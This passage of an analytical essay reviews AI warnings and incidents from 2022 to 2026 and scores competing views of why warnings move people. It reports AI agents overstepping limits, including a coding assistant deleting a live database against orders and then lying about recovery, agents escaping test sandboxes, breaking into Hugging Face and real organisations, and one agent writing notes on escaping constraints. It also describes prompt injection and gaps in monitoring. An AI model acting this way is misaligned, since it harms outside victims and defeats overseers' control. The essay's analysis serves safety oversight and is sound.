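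Their own evidence shows why that would be difficult. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in this case, along with concealment, and the company suffered harm. The world reached Level 4 in 2025 if any one item in the level's description is enough, but not if all of them are necessary, because such incidents were not widespread. The wording allows either reading, and companies and campaigners will probably choose different ones.

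The proposal lists other limits. Control may fail in a way nobody thought to watch for. By Level 4 the systems may already be in use everywhere, and they may act faster than people can respond. A low reading could also mislead, as Equifax's clean scan did, because a system that is good at hiding its goals would produce few indications.

Still, a scale like this is the sort of alarm Grace's commenter wanted somebody to pay for. If a body that governments trusted announced a move from Level 2 to Level 3, everyone would hear it at once, and nobody would look foolish for mentioning it. But unlike Cold War planners, who attached a scripted response to each kind of sign, the Institute has left its advice on what to do for later publications. A company that learned it was at Level 3 would know that things had got worse, but not whether to delay its next release.

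## How AI warnings fared from 2022 to 2026

Nobody yet announces a warning level for AI, so this section has to test the four views against a dated record of what people warned about, what they demonstrated, what went wrong and who responded. The events below are the best-known ones, so they are a sample much like the journalist's file of thefts.

| Date | Event | Type | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
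| September 2022 | Programmers describe prompt injection | Warning with demonstrations | Partial defences | No complete fix after four years |
| March and May 2023 | Two open letters on advanced AI | Warnings | Voluntary commitments, then a US executive order | 4 and 7 months after the March letter |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports a hacking campaign run largely by AI | Incident | Closed accounts, a hearing in Congress | Days for the accounts, a month for the hearing |
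| February 2026 | A security firm reports breaches of Mexican agencies | Incident | Closed accounts | Weeks |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview escapes a test environment | Demonstration | Anthropic restricts the model | None |
| 27 June 2026 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to its own agents | Demonstration nobody had planned | The test continues | 8 days to the first repair |
| 11–13 July 2026 | The agents break into Hugging Face | Incident | Pauses, letters, promises and bills | Days to months |

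### From prompt injection to Mythos Preview

An AI model takes in its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. If you ask an assistant to summarise your email, and a stranger's message contains an order to forward your bank statements, the assistant may carry out the order. The programmer Simon Willison named this flaw "prompt injection" in September 2022, after others had demonstrated it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in December 2025 that developers might never remove the flaw completely, because models have no firm boundary between instructions and data.

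One theft closely followed the pattern of the ticketing company. The makers of Cline, a coding assistant, used an AI model to sort incoming bug reports. The researcher Adnan Khan found that a report's title could carry instructions to the model, and wrote to the company on 1 January 2026. He sent reminders for five weeks and got no answer. When he published the flaw on 9 February, the company switched off the sorting within an hour. But an attacker had already used the same trick to steal a key for publishing updates, and on 17 February somebody released a version of Cline that installed an unwanted program on users' computers. People downloaded that version about 4,000 times.

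The two open letters of 2023 were less specific warnings, since neither named a flaw. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No laboratory paused. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing that July, and in October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If Yudkowsky is right that embarrassment keeps people quiet, a joint statement should have helped. It did make the subject respectable, but it didn't lead anyone to make a major sacrifice.

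Two incidents then showed AI doing real damage under human direction. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work. In February 2026, the security firm Gambit reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. Anthropic closed the accounts in both cases. Both incidents could easily be treated as ordinary crimes committed with a new tool.

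OpenAI had by then warned about its own products. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk and would set up an advisory group of security practitioners.

The April report on Claude Mythos Preview was a demonstration in the strict sense. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), researchers had told the model to try to escape. It reached the internet, emailed the researcher in charge and posted details of what it had done. Anthropic gave the model only to the organisations in Project Glasswing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, until 1 July. This binding government action came before any AI system was publicly known to have attacked anyone without being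 told to.

### The alert of 27 June

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates of the alerts and decisions.

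| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and to the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They take it offline and cancel the agents' credentials |
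| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them with the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Agents at OpenAI had reached the internet without permission in late May, 46 days before the intrusion, and had taken over an internal service by early July. Under a strict "PoC or GTFO" rule, either incident would have counted as proof that such a failure was possible. But OpenAI says the people who led the response in July did not know about the message board that others had seen in May, or understand why communication between agents mattered. They closed the route they had found, as Slock.it had done with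 the profits function, and restarted the tests two days later.

OpenAI was already running software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but not on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Similarly, Equifax's security staff had scanned for Struts, but the scan did not cover the portal where it was running.

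Workload probably mattered too. A letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) quotes press reports that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many simultaneous tests. It also quotes reports that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and that one agent had left notes on how others could get free of OpenAI's constraints.

Suppose that stopping the test on 27 June for a day to read the logs would have cost $100,000. Suppose also that the breach, which led OpenAI to delay its main training runs for weeks, cost the company $100 million, leaving out Hugging Face's loss. Stopping was then worthwhile if the chance of such a breach was above one in 1,000, and a lower estimate is hard to defend because agents had already been on the internet. A low s doesn't explain the decision either, since OpenAI bore much of the loss. The agents also read 956 secrets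 stored on the company's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The calculation may have looked different to the person on call, because stopping a colleague's test has certain and immediate downsides.

OpenAI has since changed that calculation by requiring responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With the same figures, the rule would pay for itself even if 499 out of 500 such alerts were false, since the pauses would cost $50 million and prevent a loss of $100 million. But responders who have seen hundreds of false alarms may start dismissing alerts before the deadline without checking them properly. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated flags on flawed training exercises as false positives.

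Almost everything known about the June decision comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that two researchers from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. But according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period began ten days after the alert. A letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites outside researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website, and who suggest that OpenAI knew about it by June. The letter also quotes a staff member who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

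### What other developers found

Anthropic started looking through its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while working on exercises with fictional targets. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm running the test environment. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

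The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs. Reading every run at ten minutes each would take a person about 23,500 hours, so nobody was going to find the six by chance. A search found them in a day. Anthropic could have run that search in May, but it had no reason to look.

In one incident, Claude kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. In another, an unreleased model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three uncontrolled cases prove little.

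Meta confirmed in early August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation, also during a test that Irregular ran. The news site The Information had reported the incident first, according to Fortune (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of failure because it had deliberately given agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the volunteer refused. On 28 July a security tool flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

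That compares well with OpenAI's response on 27 June, but AISI's staff had read about Hugging Face a week earlier and had good reason to be alarmed. The disclosure had not led AISI to change the test itself. When the misbehaviour began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, the test still had open internet access and nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI admits that it had once judged the risk of open access acceptable and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

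The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had materially different causes and need different remedies. The escapes at OpenAI exploited unknown flaws, while at Anthropic somebody had left access open. But all three organisations had relied on the design of the test environment and had not watched these tests closely enough to intervene.

### Letters, pauses and promises

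Politicians of both parties wrote to the companies within weeks. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general, all Republicans, told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop tests of this type until it could run them safely. The same day, the two leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, one from each party, asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta for a full timeline and argued that the country could not wait for "a more consequential incident" before setting federal standards (Blunt Rochester, 2026).

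Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* describes three more letters, sent on 10 August. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for its logs, asked Anthropic about its three incidents, and urged the Speaker of the House to hold hearings. Both companies replied, but Greg Casar's office (2026) called OpenAI's answer insufficient on 2 September because it didn't include the logs. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena for OpenAI on 24 August, which, unlike a letter, the company has to answer.

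The companies' pauses were real and expensive. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model most responsible on 25 July. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the models it planned to release next. Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its own reinforcement learning. When another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access in September, the company halted training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In June, by contrast, OpenAI staff had let a single test continue after a much stronger sign of trouble.

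Other commitments did not last as well. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would slow the release of its next model, Astra, and it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Blumenthal complained that OpenAI itself had described the new model as "less monitorable". Anthropic had promised to stop training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the promise in February, five months before the breach. Anthropic argued that a developer who paused alone while others carried on might leave the world less safe, which is the same race that Tan describes.

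By late August some of Anthropic's leaders had signed a letter asking for industry-wide coordination. On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

| Measure | Date | Does it bind anyone? |
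|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's withdrawal of two Anthropic models | 12 June to 1 July | Yes, but it has ended |
| European Commission's power to restrict and fine providers of general-purpose models | From 2 August | Yes, under a law adopted in 2024 |
| Alabama's subpoena | 24 August | Yes, but only to supply information |
| White House Accord | 29 September | No |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November | No, and it sets no deadlines |
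| Outside auditors at six companies | Due by 31 December | No, the companies agreed to it |
| AI Kill Switch Act and three later federal proposals | July to December | No, none is law |

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Reuters reported on 3 December the auditors and deadline that put the Accord into practice, which left no time to see whether the companies complied. The broadest binding powers in the table come from a European law that was already coming into force when the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under that law, and a separate document sets out what the company does beyond its legal duties.

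### Measures that came before the breach

The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced just after an incident but appears to have been drafted before the incident became public. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the breach. The sponsors added the breach to their case afterwards, and *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, cites it alongside the Commerce Department's action in June.

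Two House members, one from each party, had published a draft of a much longer AI bill in June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet of significant federal action. State attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI that month on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). California had passed a binding law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents.

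Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes more preventive work than outsiders knew about. The company says that in February it threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after finding signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic was defending itself after an embarrassment and had reason to mention this work, but its claims are specific, and outsiders usually can't see prevention. The same effort overlooked tests run by outside firms, where the three incidents happened.

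On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. This is the clearest case in the record of a developer giving up a lot because of an argument. But Anthropic had disclosed three incidents four months earlier, and these may have affected the mood in which people made the decision even if they didn't prompt it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

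### Other reasons people acted

Models' growing ability helped cause the breach and also explains some of the response. OpenAI said it slowed Astra because of the model's hacking skill, and that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face breach. The Commerce Department acted on capability alone. Both would probably have acted even without the July breach, and some of the autumn's promises might still have been made.

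Resignations kept the subject in the news. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four senior ethics and safety staff who had recently left OpenAI by mid-August. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention. The surge came two months after the Hugging Face breach and three weeks before the Accord, so Coxon's resignation may have contributed as much to the Accord as the breach did. But the summer's incidents may have contributed to the resignation.

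The November elections gave politicians a motive to write letters. Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, though mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside local races, but that strong legislation had become much more likely. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so the elections can't explain anything that companies did in August.

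The timing strongly suggests that the breach led to the responses of the first few weeks. The letters to OpenAI mention it, Anthropic says it prompted the search of its own tests, and OpenAI stopped the model responsible. By November, there were too many other causes to separate out the breach's effect.

### Why July drew attention

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Few people outside the field noticed them.

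| Event | Did a person order an attack on a real target? | Did it harm an outsider? | Who told the public first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking campaign reported in November 2025 | Yes | Yes | The developer |
| Mexican agencies | Yes | Yes | A security firm |
| Mythos Preview's escape | No, only an escape | No | The developer |
| Claude's test incidents, from April | No | Yes | Nobody until 30 July |
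| Hugging Face | No | Yes | The victim |

Before July, the public had not seen a case in which an AI system attacked an outsider without being told to. Claude had done so in April, but nobody had discovered it, so it caused no alarm. Hugging Face had also disclosed the breach before it knew who was responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter private even if it had wanted to.

A similar case supports this. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that the day before OpenAI took responsibility for the breach, it described pausing a different unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. The developer and type of failure were the same, but no company was harmed. The letters OpenAI received in early August were about the Hugging Face breach. The comparison is imperfect because the larger story would have drawn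 attention away from the smaller one anyway.

Some people had also been waiting for an incident like the breach. Lieu and Moran had a draft ready, and campaigners had a list of demands. Within ten days, Public Citizen published *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), which called for an investigation. This fits Kingdon's account of problems meeting solutions that already exist. Each new disclosure in August then gave reporters a reason to cover the breach again.

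As Gwern had predicted, people drew different conclusions from the same facts, and not everyone saw a warning shot. OpenAI itself used the words "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last one we get. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face what had happened.

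### Scoring the four views

Each view made predictions about what would move people, when, and how far they would go.

| View | What moved people | When | How far they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most warnings come to nothing | Partly right | Right | Partly right |
| Those warned don't bear the loss | Partly right | Mostly wrong | Right |
| Warnings get lost | Right inside OpenAI | Right inside OpenAI | Partly right |
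| We remember only the failures | Partly right | Partly right | Can't tell |

One view is that most warnings come to nothing. As it predicts, the open letters of 2023 didn't produce a pause, but the breach produced several within weeks. The events of 27 June count against this view, because people had proof from a demonstration on their own systems and still let the test run. Anthropic's delay in November also counts against it, because the company took costly action without a new demonstration. The companies did more than repair the exact failure they had seen, though they made the most specific repairs first.

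**Those warned don't bear the loss.** This view would explain the voluntary promises, the bills that nobody has passed and the withdrawn pledge to pause. But OpenAI and Anthropic halted valuable work before any court or regulator made them. Anthropic also told the public about break-ins that at least two of the three victims had not noticed. A company that cared only about its own losses had a strong reason to keep quiet, although it may have feared a leak, as Meta's case suggests it should. The companies were probably protecting their reputations, and if s includes damage to reputation, the view becomes hard to refute.

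The view that warnings get lost best fits the events inside OpenAI. One team saw the message board in May, another led the response in July, and nobody who knew both facts had the power to stop the tests. OpenAI's remedy, clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run, follows from this view. The view also predicts that similar organisations will behave differently, and the evidence for that is mixed. AISI stopped its tests in an hour, but OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all left the same gap in their monitoring. That suggests a shared belief that test environments were safe, more than a warning lost at each organisation. The view also doesn't explain why Congress wrote letters but passed no law.

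**We remember only the failures.** The draft dated 13 July, California's law and Anthropic's spring repairs were all responses made before any loss, and most people heard of the repairs only after the company had a failure to apologise for. Other companies may have made many more such responses. But this view also predicts that action will be roughly in proportion to the risk. Testing that would take a full list of the warnings developers received between 2022 and 2026 and what they did about each, which nobody has. The closest is METR's set of 44 incidents, which includes only cases where something went wrong.

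These scores are rough. If the alert of 27 June counts as an ordinary warning and not a demonstration, the first view scores much better, because it predicts that staff will dismiss an alert that is one of many. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff had cleared that month, and that number would be the most useful one for settling the question.
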